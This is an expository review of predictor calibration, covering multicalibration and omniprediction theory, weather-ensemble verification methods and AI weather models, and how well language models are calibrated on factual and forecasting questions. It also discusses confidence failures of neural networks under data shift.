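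Evaluators often check the calibration of only the probability that a classifier gives to its top answer. Zhao and colleagues also prove that this weaker form of calibration is equivalent to decision calibration for people whose only choice is between giving an answer and saying "I don't know", with a fixed penalty for abstaining. It doesn't guarantee decision calibration for people who face other choices.

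By acting only on an omnipredictor's forecasts, any decision-maker whose loss function belongs to a broad family can do nearly as well as the best rule in a chosen class. In *Omnipredictors*, Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) proved that a predictor multicalibrated on a class of rules is an omnipredictor for convex losses that don't change too abruptly, and showed that this can fail for non-convex losses.

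*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) presents a later theorem that covers non-convex losses and needs only calibration and multiaccuracy. In the laboratory's case, if outcomes were simulated by coin tosses weighted by the forecasts, no rule could beat acting on the forecasts. Calibration ensures that acting on the forecasts gives the same average loss with real outcomes as with simulated ones. Multiaccuracy ensures the same for the rule "run only textbook procedures", as long as C contains both the textbook and forum groups, so that rule can't beat acting on the forecasts in reality either. With forecasts of 80% and 20%, the laboratory runs the textbook procedures and gains the full 0.5 per procedure considered. Another laboratory, with a loss of 10 for each failure, can use the same forecasts and run nothing.

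Evaluators also need to measure how far a real predictor falls short. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) studies the most that any decision-maker could gain by reinterpreting the forecasts, for instance by treating 100% as 90%. If decision-makers may reinterpret forecasts in any way, no finite sample is enough to estimate this quantity reliably. The same is true if they may use only smooth reinterpretations, even though evaluators can estimate the smooth calibration error efficiently. Estimation becomes practical if the reinterpretations must keep the forecasts in order, so that a higher forecast never comes to mean a lower risk. The paper also proves guarantees for two standard correction methods, isotonic regression, which fits the best order-preserving correction, and binning with the same number of forecasts in each bin. Each method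 produces a single correction that does nearly as well as the best in a whole family of corrections, under every proper loss at once.

### When the population changes

All these guarantees concern the population that supplied the data. Kim, Kern and colleagues, in *Universal adaptability* (2022), found a condition under which they extend to another population. First, the relation between a case's features X and its outcome Y must be the same in both, so that only the mix of cases changes. Let w(x) be how much more common cases like x are in the new population than in the old one. Then

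average of Y − f(X) in the new population = average of w(X) × (Y − f(X)) in the old one.

If w belongs to the class C, now extended from groups to weightings, multiaccuracy on the old population keeps the right-hand side within α of zero. The predictor's average forecast is then within α of the true average in the new population, even though training used no data from that population. If C contains only an approximation to w, a worse approximation allows a larger error.

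Suppose the laboratory's next batch is 90% forum procedures. The weights are 0.2 for textbook procedures and 1.8 for forum ones, and 26% of the batch will work. Forecasts of 80% for textbook procedures and 20% for forum ones give exactly that average, while the original predictor still gives 50%. But if the next batch consists only of long procedures, half from each source, 40% will work, and those same forecasts average 50%. A class that contains only the textbook and forum groups can't represent that change. If the new batch includes a kind of procedure that never appeared in the old data, no finite weighting of that data can reproduce the batch.

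Kim and colleagues' guarantee covers only the population average. *HappyMap* (2023) extends the approach to individual predictions and uncertainty measures, and *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives conditions under which a predictor also stays approximately multicalibrated in the new population. Both still require the class to contain or closely approximate the right weighting.

### Multicalibration in practice

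Ordinary training may already provide much of this calibration across groups. If a network is miscalibrated on a group, correcting its predictions there reduces squared error. So if slightly larger networks could barely improve on a trained network's squared error, the trained network can't be badly miscalibrated on any group that a small network can recognise. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) develops this argument for networks that minimise the loss, but real training may stop well short of the minimum.

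Correction should therefore help most where training leaves large errors. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) found that predictors trained on indirect or incomplete labels were less well calibrated, which made later correction especially useful. Its experiments include income and credit data, an image classifier, and a text classifier built on the language model BERT.

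Some newer methods don't require anyone to list the groups. They train decision trees on each case's features and current forecast, so the trees find the regions where forecasts are wrong. Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* that one such method, *MCGrad* (2025), already runs at web scale. They prove that the multicalibration error on the training data shrinks towards zero, with a bound proportional to 1/√T after T rounds. Their bound for new cases shrinks much more slowly, in inverse proportion to the sixth root of the number of training cases, so halving it takes 64 times as much data. In their experiments on real data, they had to stop the corrections early to get good results on held-out cases.

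### Groups of questions

For a predictor that answers any question in natural language, a group could be any set of questions that somebody can describe, such as "questions about whether a chemical procedure will work" or "questions whose main evidence is a single witness". A language model could be used to sort questions into these groups. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are about 10⁸⁰ possible descriptions of 20 words. Because the data bound depends on the logarithm of the number of groups, it would be only about 27 times the bound for a thousand groups. But evaluators couldn't check every description, so they would need a learning method that searches for violations, and they couldn't be sure that it had found them all.

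Rare groups are harder to handle. If the smallest group makes up one question in a million instead of one in a hundred, the data bound grows by a factor of a million. Evaluators also have to decide which population of questions those shares refer to. A test set drawn from examinations and forecasting competitions has a different mix of questions from the one users will ask, and it may contain none of the kind that worries the designers most.

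When the guardrail withholds an answer, nobody learns whether releasing it would have led to harm. For the group of questions it blocks, evaluators therefore can't check the forecasts of harm after release against outcomes, even though those forecasts are the reason for blocking them.

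## How do weather forecasters check their probabilities?

Weather forecasters compare their probabilities with what happened, which is measured in the same way whatever they forecast. If a weather centre gives Montreal a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, a rain gauge will show by the end of that day whether it rained. Centres repeat this every day for thousands of places and score the results by internationally agreed rules. Few other fields produce so many probabilities that anyone can check.

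Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the Brier score in 1950 to evaluate weather forecasts. In 1965 the Bureau began publishing probabilities of rain nationwide, which forecasters chose partly by judgement. In the 1970s Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler examined such forecasts and found them well calibrated. Since the early 1990s, forecasters have relied increasingly on probabilities from ensembles.

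### From an ensemble to a probability

A weather model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and calculates how it will change. Small errors in that estimate can grow into large ones within days, so forecasting centres run the model many times from slightly different starting points, often with random variations in the model as well. The set of runs is called an ensemble, and each run is a member. If 15 of 50 members produce rain in Montreal, the forecast probability is 30%.

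The smallest probability above zero that a 50-member forecast can give is 2%. If a model gives an event a 1% chance, there is about a 60% chance that none of the 50 members will show it, and the forecast will then be 0%. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the company increased its hurricane forecasts from 50 to 1,000 members for this reason. More members bring the forecast closer to the probability that the model implies, but they can't correct a fault in the model.

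### Rank histograms

Suppose four members forecast tomorrow's maximum temperature in Montreal as 18, 19, 21 and 22 degrees. These values divide the temperature scale into five intervals. If the maximum turns out to be 23 degrees, it falls in the highest interval and has rank 5.

*Rank histograms of stratified Monte-Carlo ensembles* (Siegert, Bröcker and Kantz, 2012) describes the underlying requirement as statistical consistency, which means that the members and the outcome should behave like draws from the same distribution. All five ranks are then equally likely, so a histogram of the ranks over many days should be flat. The table shows the expected counts when temperatures follow a bell curve and the ensemble has the right centre but may be too narrow or too wide.

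| Width of the ensemble | Days | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Rank 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 300 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Half the correct width | 300 | 94 | 39 | 34 | 39 | 94 |
| Twice the correct width | 300 | 34 | 72 | 88 | 72 | 34 |
| Half in winter, twice in summer | 600 | 128 | 111 | 122 | 111 | 128 |

An ensemble that is too narrow gives a U-shaped histogram, because the outcome often falls outside all the members, while one that is too wide gives a histogram with a hump in the middle. The last ensemble has the wrong width every day, yet its histogram is almost flat. With 600 independent days, chance alone usually produces larger departures from 120 per rank than this histogram shows.

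Hamill (2001) warned in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* that unreliable ensembles can produce flat histograms in this way. Separate histograms for winter and summer would expose the fault here, just as checking calibration within groups exposes errors that cancel overall. A U shape can mean that an ensemble is too narrow, but Hamill showed that it can also come from an ensemble that is too warm on some days and too cold on others, or from errors in the observations. An ensemble can also have a flat histogram for each of two towns but give the wrong probability that both flood together.

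### Spread against error

Forecasters also compare the ensemble's spread with its error. The spread is the typical distance of the members from their mean, and the error is the typical distance of that mean from the outcome, both calculated as root mean squares. In a consistent ensemble, the ratio of spread to error should be 1. Chance makes the mean of a small ensemble less accurate. It adds 25% to the squared error with four members and 2% with 50, so evaluators correct for it.

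After the correction, the ratio is 0.5 for the narrow ensemble in the table and 2 for the wide one. For the ensemble that changes with the season, it is about 1.46 if both seasons are equally hard to predict, so the ratio reveals the fault that the histogram didn't show. But the ratio can miss other faults. An ensemble with half the correct width in winter and 1.32 times the correct width in summer would have a ratio of about 1 but a slightly U-shaped histogram.

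### The continuous ranked probability score

An uninformative ensemble made of past temperatures for the same date would pass both checks if the climate were stable, so forecasters compare ensembles by a proper score, usually the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It applies the Brier penalty to every possible temperature threshold and adds up the results:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx,

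where F(x) is the forecast probability of a temperature of x or less, y is the outcome, and 1[y ≤ x] is 1 if the outcome was x or less and 0 otherwise. For an ensemble, this equals the average distance from the members to the outcome, minus half the average distance between two members picked at random, where the same member may be picked twice.

With members at 18, 19, 21 and 22 degrees and an outcome of 23, the first average is 3 degrees and the second is 1.75, so the CRPS is 3 − 1.75/2 = 2.125 degrees. Lower scores are better. The CRPS of a single forecast with no spread is the size of its error, so a forecast of 20 degrees would score 3. If the outcome had been 20, that forecast would have scored 0 and the ensemble 0.625. Compared with the single forecast, the ensemble scores slightly worse when the outcome is close to 20 and better when it is further away.

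### Skill against long-run averages

A CRPS of 2 degrees might be excellent in a Montreal spring and poor in the tropics, where temperatures vary little. Forecasters therefore report skill, which is 1 − (score of the forecast)/(score of a reference forecast). The usual reference is climatology, the long-run frequencies for that place and season. In the earlier example of a hundred days, half of them wet, A's constant forecast of 50% is climatology. B's Brier skill is 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64, and C's is 0.60. Negative skill means the forecast scored worse than climatology.

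Relative economic value measures how much a forecast improves decisions, on a scale from 0 for following climatology to 1 for following a perfect forecast. Someone deciding whether to prepare for a storm should do so when its probability exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss that preparing would prevent.

Some years are easier to forecast than others, even relative to climatology. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) therefore also measures its progress against forecasts from ERA5, a system that combines observations with a 2016 version of its model. If both sets of forecasts improve in the same year, the weather was probably easier to predict.

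### How learned models perform

Learned weather models predict from patterns in past weather instead of solving the equations of atmospheric physics, though most still need a physics-based system to estimate the starting conditions. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) trained a model on weather from 1979 to 2018 and tested it on 2019. The model's 50-member ensemble had a better CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. GenCast's rank histograms were mostly flat, and its ratio of spread to error was usually close to 1.

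GenCast also forecast extremes better than ECMWF. For temperatures above the 99.99th percentile, its one-day forecasts had 1.9 times the economic value of ECMWF's when preparing cost a twentieth of the loss it prevented. The main results exclude rainfall because Price and colleagues didn't trust the rainfall data in ERA5.

They also built an ensemble from GraphCast, an earlier model that produces a single forecast, by varying its starting conditions. This ensemble was consistently overconfident, with U-shaped histograms, and beat ECMWF's ensemble on only 27% of the combinations. GraphCast was trained to minimise squared error, which favours the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm is equally likely to strike either of two towns, that average is a weak storm over both.

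ECMWF avoided much of this blurring in its own AI ensemble by training it on a form of the CRPS (*AIFS-CRPS*, 2024). The 51-member ensemble, AIFS ENS, went into daily operation on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that AIFS ENS's errors several days ahead are typically 5–15% lower than those of the physics-based ensemble. Its position errors for tropical cyclones are also much smaller, but the storms it predicts are too weak.

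ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues*, a public list covering current and past versions, describes further faults. The ensemble's spread exceeds its error for a range of variables, so it is underconfident. Beyond about ten days, physically impossible patterns can appear over high ground, and tiny amounts of rain can appear in deserts where none should fall. Cloud fields have less fine detail than the other variables. The second version, introduced in May 2026, limits the values some variables can take to make the forecasts more physically consistent.

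Which forecast scores better can also depend on the data used to check it. Forecasters often use an "analysis", a complete map of the weather that a model reconstructs from observations. ECMWF found that AIFS ENS could look worse than the physics-based ensemble at short lead times when both were scored against the physics-based system's own analyses. The difference disappeared when ECMWF scored them against measurements from ground stations and weather balloons. Using those measurements, ECMWF also found that the physics-based ensemble was better at forecasting wind near the ground.

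### Google DeepMind's hurricane model

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, *Nature*, August 2026) tested Google DeepMind's hurricane model on storms from 2023 and 2024. The model's storm track forecasts were as accurate as those ECMWF's physics-based ensemble made about 27 hours later, and its track probabilities were more reliable. It also forecast storm strength better on average than HAFS, a specialised US hurricane model, though HAFS was more accurate in a fair number of individual cases.

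In the paper's *Peer Review File* (2026), one referee noted that training scored each location and variable separately, so the ensemble could be calibrated at every point while getting the structure of the weather wrong. Alet and colleagues addressed this kind of concern by scoring averages and maxima over regions up to 3,828 kilometres across. Their model beat GenCast on all the averages and 99% of the maxima. Its fine detail mostly matched real weather, apart from a small artificial pattern at the spacing of its internal grid.

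Another referee objected that some comparisons included only storms that every model had predicted. This favours models that may miss many storms but do well on the few they forecast. The objection doesn't apply to the track and wind-speed probabilities, because Alet and colleagues scored those on all forecasts.

The 2026 season tested the model on storms that formed after it was built. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, by 6 September, the model's five-day track forecasts had been up to 30% more accurate than the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center. The two were about equally accurate on storm strength. Hurricane Isaias struck Florida in October. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes an analysis in which Google DeepMind's ensembles had the best energy score, a version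 of the CRPS for positions. The physics-based ensembles placed the landfall too far west and at least a day late.

Isaias is only one storm, and the season's track errors don't test calibration. The scoring also wasn't fully independent of the developers. James Franklin compiled the season's figures, and Wallace Hogsett's company analysed Isaias. Both names appear on the *Nature* paper's author list.

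### What AI evaluators could copy

Google DeepMind has published live hurricane forecasts since June 2025. ECMWF runs a public contest in which 42 teams submit forecasts every week for conditions several weeks ahead. It posts the scores weekly and totals them every 13 weeks. Evaluators of a general predictor could likewise collect its answers before anyone knows the outcomes. An organisation with no stake in the predictor could run a similar contest for other questions and compare the scores with those of a fixed reference forecaster, so that an easy set of questions wouldn't look like progress.

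Routinely publishing results, especially unflattering ones, would also help. ECMWF presents its scores to an advisory committee every year, and it acknowledges in its evaluation report that some other centres have overtaken it in forecasting surface weather.

Evaluators could also measure a predictor's regular errors and correct them without retraining it. ECMWF's single-run AI model underestimated the winds of tropical cyclones in 2025 by almost 29 knots on average. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues trained a second model on storms from 2016 to 2024 to predict these errors (*Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, 2026). On the held-out 2025 storms, the correction reduced the bias to about 2 knots. For storms that strengthened rapidly, the typical error fell from about 70 knots to 23, but the corrected forecasts still underestimated some peaks. This kind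 of correction requires enough past cases with similar errors.

General predictors will often lack those cases. Even weather forecasters have less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, because many forecasts concern the same storm. Alet and colleagues therefore resampled whole storms when they tested whether differences in accuracy could be due to chance. A predictor that answers questions about wars, new chemicals and company failures may have only a few independent cases of each kind.

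Outcomes are also harder to determine for chatbots than for weather. Meteorologists sometimes disagree about a storm's strength, partly because some agencies average wind speed over one minute and others over ten, but they can resolve the disagreement by choosing one definition. No instrument can measure whether a chatbot's answer contributed to an attack, and experts who examine the same evidence may disagree.

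Weather centres forecast the same variables for the same places every day, so their past scores indicate how reliable their next forecasts will be. But users of a general predictor choose which questions to ask, and their choices can undermine its calibration. For example, someone who tries ten wordings of a dangerous request and keeps the one with the lowest estimate of harm will tend to get an estimate that is too low, even if the predictor is well calibrated across all ten.

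## How well calibrated are language models on questions with known answers?

Language models are the closest thing to a general predictor that evaluators can test today, because they answer questions on almost any subject. But a model's "confidence" can mean at least three different quantities, so evaluators have to decide which one to score.

### Three kinds of confidence

A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and multiplying the probabilities of the pieces in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. If a user asks for the capital of France, the model may split its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Each wording can have a low probability even if the model almost never names another city. In a multiple-choice question, one letter is the whole answer, so the probability of that letter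 can serve as the model's probability that the answer is right.

Measuring agreement between repeated answers avoids the problem of wording. Evaluators ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and group the answers that mean the same thing. If seven answers out of ten name Paris, the agreement is 70%. This estimates how often the model will answer "Paris", which may differ from the probability that Paris is right, because a model that has learned a popular error could repeat it every time.

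Evaluators can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Of the three quantities, only this one is explicitly a probability that a statement is true. But the model generates the number in the same way as any other text, so it may have little connection to the facts. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) cites work by Harsha and colleagues in which stated confidence averaged 94% whether the model's explanation was good or bad. Evaluators can use any of the three quantities as a probability of truth if it matches how often the answers are right, but they have to check that separately for each.

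In 2022, researchers at Anthropic found that large pretrained models, which have learned only to predict text, were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the pretrained version of GPT-4 was also well calibrated, but became less so after further training, which included learning from human preferences.

### Why pretraining can calibrate meanings

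Those results concerned the probabilities of single words or letters. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked when agreement between full answers would also be calibrated. Suppose that whenever 70% of a model's answers to a question agree, the shared answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the combined probability of all wordings of that answer to 60% would reduce the logarithmic training loss. If there are only two possible answers, the average loss falls from 0.696 to 0.673. Pretraining should already have made such a simple improvement, much as ordinary training can calibrate a network on groups that a small network can recognise.

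But the model generates one word at a time, so the correction has to begin with the first word. That is possible only if the model's internal state already contains a good estimate of how likely the model is to give each answer. It often does for short factual answers. When a model works through an arithmetic problem step by step, the final answer depends on steps it hasn't yet generated, so the estimate may not be available in time. Reinforcement learning to follow instructions can also break calibration, because it rewards something other than predicting text accurately.

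Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such simple improvement exists. They proved weaker claims for the other steps of the argument. They tested the predictions on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, using four sets of questions. Each model answered in a word, in a sentence or after step-by-step reasoning, both before and after instruction training. The models were reliably well calibrated only before instruction training, and only when they answered in a word or a sentence.

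Most people use instruction-trained models, many of which reason at length before answering, so the theory gives no reason to expect their agreement to be calibrated. But developers can train for calibration directly. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that models asked to judge hypotheses from evidence were systematically underconfident. Further training on proper scoring rules improved both their calibration and their ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. Rescaling the original probabilities improved calibration almost as much, but it couldn't improve the ranking of the hypotheses.

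### Forecasting real events

Forecasting tests whether a model can do more than recall facts. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the best-known comparison of models with people. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and a program generates the other half from data such as share prices. The benchmark compares models with a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

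In October 2025, superforecasters led the best model by 0.017 Brier points, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that models would catch up in November 2026. Models appear to have caught up by July 2026, when the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for news and combines the forecasts of several models.

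*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, reports that as of 11 August, Cassi's system scored 76.6 on market questions and the superforecasters scored 75.6, on an index where a perfect forecaster scores 100. However, the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, the answers to only 57 of their market questions are known, and the AI systems answered different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is sound. The superforecasters' score also fell by 4.7 points between April and August, although their forecasts hadn't changed, because the index depends on the difficulty of the whole pool of questions.

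The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem by giving people and AI systems the same questions at the same time. In the second quarter of 2025, its team of ten professionals beat the best AI systems by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the lead fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. The summer gap is indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.935), so the best AI systems are now about level with expert forecasters on questions of this kind.

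These contests rank forecasters by overall accuracy, but Li, Li and Cong (2026) separated calibration from resolution in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*. They asked six models released in 2024 and 2025 a total of 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without letting them search for information. On the more recent questions, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for always forecasting the overall frequency. The table shows Murphy's decomposition for Claude Opus.

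| Component | Questions resolved by the end of 2024 | Questions resolved from 30 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

The model was better calibrated on the recent questions but less able to tell which events would happen. Perfect calibration would have lowered its score on those questions only from 0.193 to 0.181. Li and colleagues' models had no access to news, whereas *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) gave four models saved search results for 144 questions from prediction markets. All four were less accurate than the market prices. When a model was much less accurate than the market, missing public information accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading the evidence. Switching to another search service changed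 a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested agents built on eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 287 questions. Searching improved every agent's Brier score. On the 54 questions linked to Polymarket, the leading agents matched the market price, but over all the questions, the best agent's Brier score was only about 31% lower than that of a constant 50% forecast. Wang and colleagues also measured expected calibration error with ten bins, but 287 questions are too few to detect small errors that way. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster spread 287 forecasts evenly over the bins, chance alone would produce an error of about 0.06.

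### Predicting experiments

Prediction markets provide little information about laboratory science, which matters more for the proposed uses of a scientist AI. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, January 2026) contains 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments reported in papers after March 2025. Each question describes the set-up, and the model must predict the result by choosing between options, writing a short text or giving a number.

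The 15 models tested answered 14% to 26% of the questions correctly, and human experts answered about 20% correctly. Background notes written by experts raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points on average, while notes the models wrote for themselves usually lowered it.

Sehwag and colleagues also asked the models and experts to rate, from 1 to 5, their confidence in each answer and how feasible it was to predict the result without running the experiment. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% even when both ratings were high. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they considered infeasible to about 80% on those they considered feasible. Their overall accuracy was only about 20%, so they can't have considered many questions feasible (about a fifth, if every question fell into one of these two groups).

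Sehwag and colleagues describe this as poor calibration, but the lack of resolution is a more serious fault, because a scientist can't use the ratings to decide which predictions to trust. The strongest models tested were Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

### How tests on past events mislead

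A question about the past tests forecasting only if the model hasn't already learned the answer. Otherwise, the model could look like an excellent forecaster by recalling what happened. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, asked four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, about 1,300 Polymarket questions that had resolved in 2023 and 2024. They gave one point for recalling the outcome with accurate details and half a point for recalling it with errors. Average scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.87 across models and subjects. One model correctly recalled that Anna Sawai had won an Emmy but got the date of the ceremony wrong by a week.

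To avoid testing a model on outcomes in its training data, evaluators usually use only questions that resolved after that data ends, but this is easy to get wrong. Li and colleagues treated questions resolved from 30 June 2025 as new to every Claude model, although they list January 2026 as the training cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4.6. By their count, about 480 of the roughly 1,150 questions treated as new to that model had resolved before its cutoff. The overlap doesn't seem to have helped it much, since Claude Opus 4.1, with a cutoff in March 2025, scored slightly better. Evaluators can also test each model without search, as Wang and colleagues did. Their best model then scored only a little above a constant 50% forecast, which suggests that it hadn't learned the outcomes in training.

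Search can also reveal answers, even when evaluators restrict it to pages with early dates. For example, a website may rewrite its preview of a football match as a report of the result but keep the original date. Tao and colleagues ran the same searches before and after their questions resolved. Despite date filters, the later searches virtually revealed the outcome for up to 92% of the questions. To prevent this, they save the search results while a question is still open and give models only those results.

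Wang and colleagues instead combined an archive of old pages with live search, and used another model to screen the live pages. The screening model received neither the question nor the answer, so it couldn't select evidence that favoured the outcome. It withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. A more careful review of a sample of 3,087 pages found 14 that disclosed later information but had passed the ordinary screening.

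Hindsight can bias which questions get written. Someone who reads that a strike closed a port may write a question about whether a strike will close that port, while nobody writes one about the many ports that stayed open. A forecaster who gives the strike a sensibly low probability will score badly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions were written with the outcomes visible. For regular announcements, they reduce this bias by setting the threshold with a fixed rule. For example, one question is whether British economic growth in the second quarter of 2026 will exceed 0.6%, the figure first reported for the previous quarter, which was public on the forecast date.

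Live tests avoid leaked answers and hindsight, but they let models copy existing forecasts. ForecastBench shows participants a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus calculated that submitting this price unchanged would score 70.93 on market questions. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The institute's baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. A forecast close to the price may not be copied, since a good forecaster may reach the same number independently. Evaluators can report how far each forecaster improves on the price, or hide prices from the models, as Tao and colleagues do. Metaculus likewise hides the professionals' forecasts from the AI systems.

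When outcomes are correlated, any of these tests is less informative than it would be with the same number of independent questions. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it has since solved one. Fifty questions about AI progress in the same year would largely test whether a forecaster had anticipated its overall speed. Even if the correlation between errors on any two questions is only 0.1, the average score on 100 questions is about as precise as one from nine independent questions.

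Tao and colleagues reduce this problem by allowing at most one question per real-world event. Evaluators can also spread questions over many forecast dates, whereas Wang and colleagues posed all of theirs as of 1 July 2026. Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.75 between the squared errors of different Claude models on the more recent questions, so agreement among those models adds little evidence that a forecast is right.

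## What happens to a neural network's confidence when the data change?

A predictor that is well calibrated on election questions can be badly calibrated on questions about chemical accidents. Training fits a neural network to its training data but does little to control its output for inputs unlike that data. Two networks can give the same answers on every training example and opposite answers elsewhere, so their training scores are no basis for choosing between them.

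Many classifiers also become more confident as inputs get further from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from ReLUs, simple units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions. Within each region, it uses a linear formula to compute a score for each class, then converts the gaps between scores into probabilities. Scaling up almost any input eventually moves it into a region that extends to infinity. As the scaling continues, one class's score pulls steadily ahead of the others, so its probability approaches 100%.

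For example, a gap of 2 between the scores of two classes gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 88%. Ten times as far out, the gap might be 20, and the probability would be about two parts in a billion short of 100%. Halving all the scores would still leave it above 99.99%.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded, but it shows that the problem can come from the network's structure. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, which compare each input with stored training examples, return to roughly equal probabilities far from the data. They also trained ordinary image classifiers on random noise, penalizing confident answers. This lowered confidence on both noise and unrelated images.

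### Changes in the inputs and changes in the answers

Google Research's *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* describes networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their accuracy varied widely at hospitals that hadn't supplied training data, partly because hospitals take and process the images in subtly different ways.

Suppose a shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without it. At the first hospital, 10% of patients have pneumonia, so 26% of X-rays show the shadow. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the shadow has a 31% chance of pneumonia, and a perfect learner would report that probability. At a second hospital, 38% of X-rays show the shadow. The table lists two possible explanations.

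| | First hospital | Second hospital, if only the mix of X-rays differs | Second hospital, if pneumonia is more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays with the shadow | 26% | 38% | 38% |
| Chance of pneumonia with the shadow | 31% | 31% | 63% |
| Chance of pneumonia without it | 3% | 3% | 10% |
| Patients with pneumonia | 10% | 13% | 30% |

Covariate shift, a change in the inputs alone, can't make a perfect learner miscalibrated. If every patient given a 31% forecast really has a 31% chance of pneumonia, about 31% of them will have it, however many arrive. In the last column, the relation between X-rays and pneumonia has changed, so the old probabilities are wrong even though the learner made no mistake at the first hospital.

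Real predictors are imperfect, so covariate shift can harm them too. For instance, a constant forecast of 10% would be calibrated only at the first hospital. A network may also fail because the second hospital's machine produces images unlike any in the network's training data. In a more extreme case, a classifier that can only output "pneumonia" or "healthy" receives an X-ray of a patient with tuberculosis, so neither option is correct.

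### Image classifiers under corruption

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran the best-known early test in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained classifiers on ordinary photographs from the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 collections, then tested them on 80 corrupted versions of each test set, made with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities each.

They compared several ways of producing probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all of a network's scores by one number, chosen to give the best probabilities on held-out data. This changes the network's confidence but not its preferred answer. Dropout runs the network many times with random parts switched off and averages the results. A deep ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks (ten here) trained from different random starting points. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE) across the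 corrupted sets.

| Method | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Dropout | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Temperature scaling worked well on uncorrupted images and under mild corruption, but its calibration error rose sharply as the corruption became stronger. The ensembles performed best as the corruption increased, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. Doubling the width of a single network didn't help, so the ensembles' advantage didn't come simply from size. The networks in an ensemble give similar predictions where the training data constrain them and often give different ones elsewhere. If one gives 99% to "cat" and another gives 99% to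 "dog", their average is about 50% for each. But if the corruption leads every network to the same confident error, the average will also be confident and wrong.

The ranking also varied between tasks. On handwritten digits, a Bayesian method that was hard to train on larger problems did best. On advertising data with scrambled categories, temperature scaling had a median ECE of 0.113, worse than the 0.097 with no correction.

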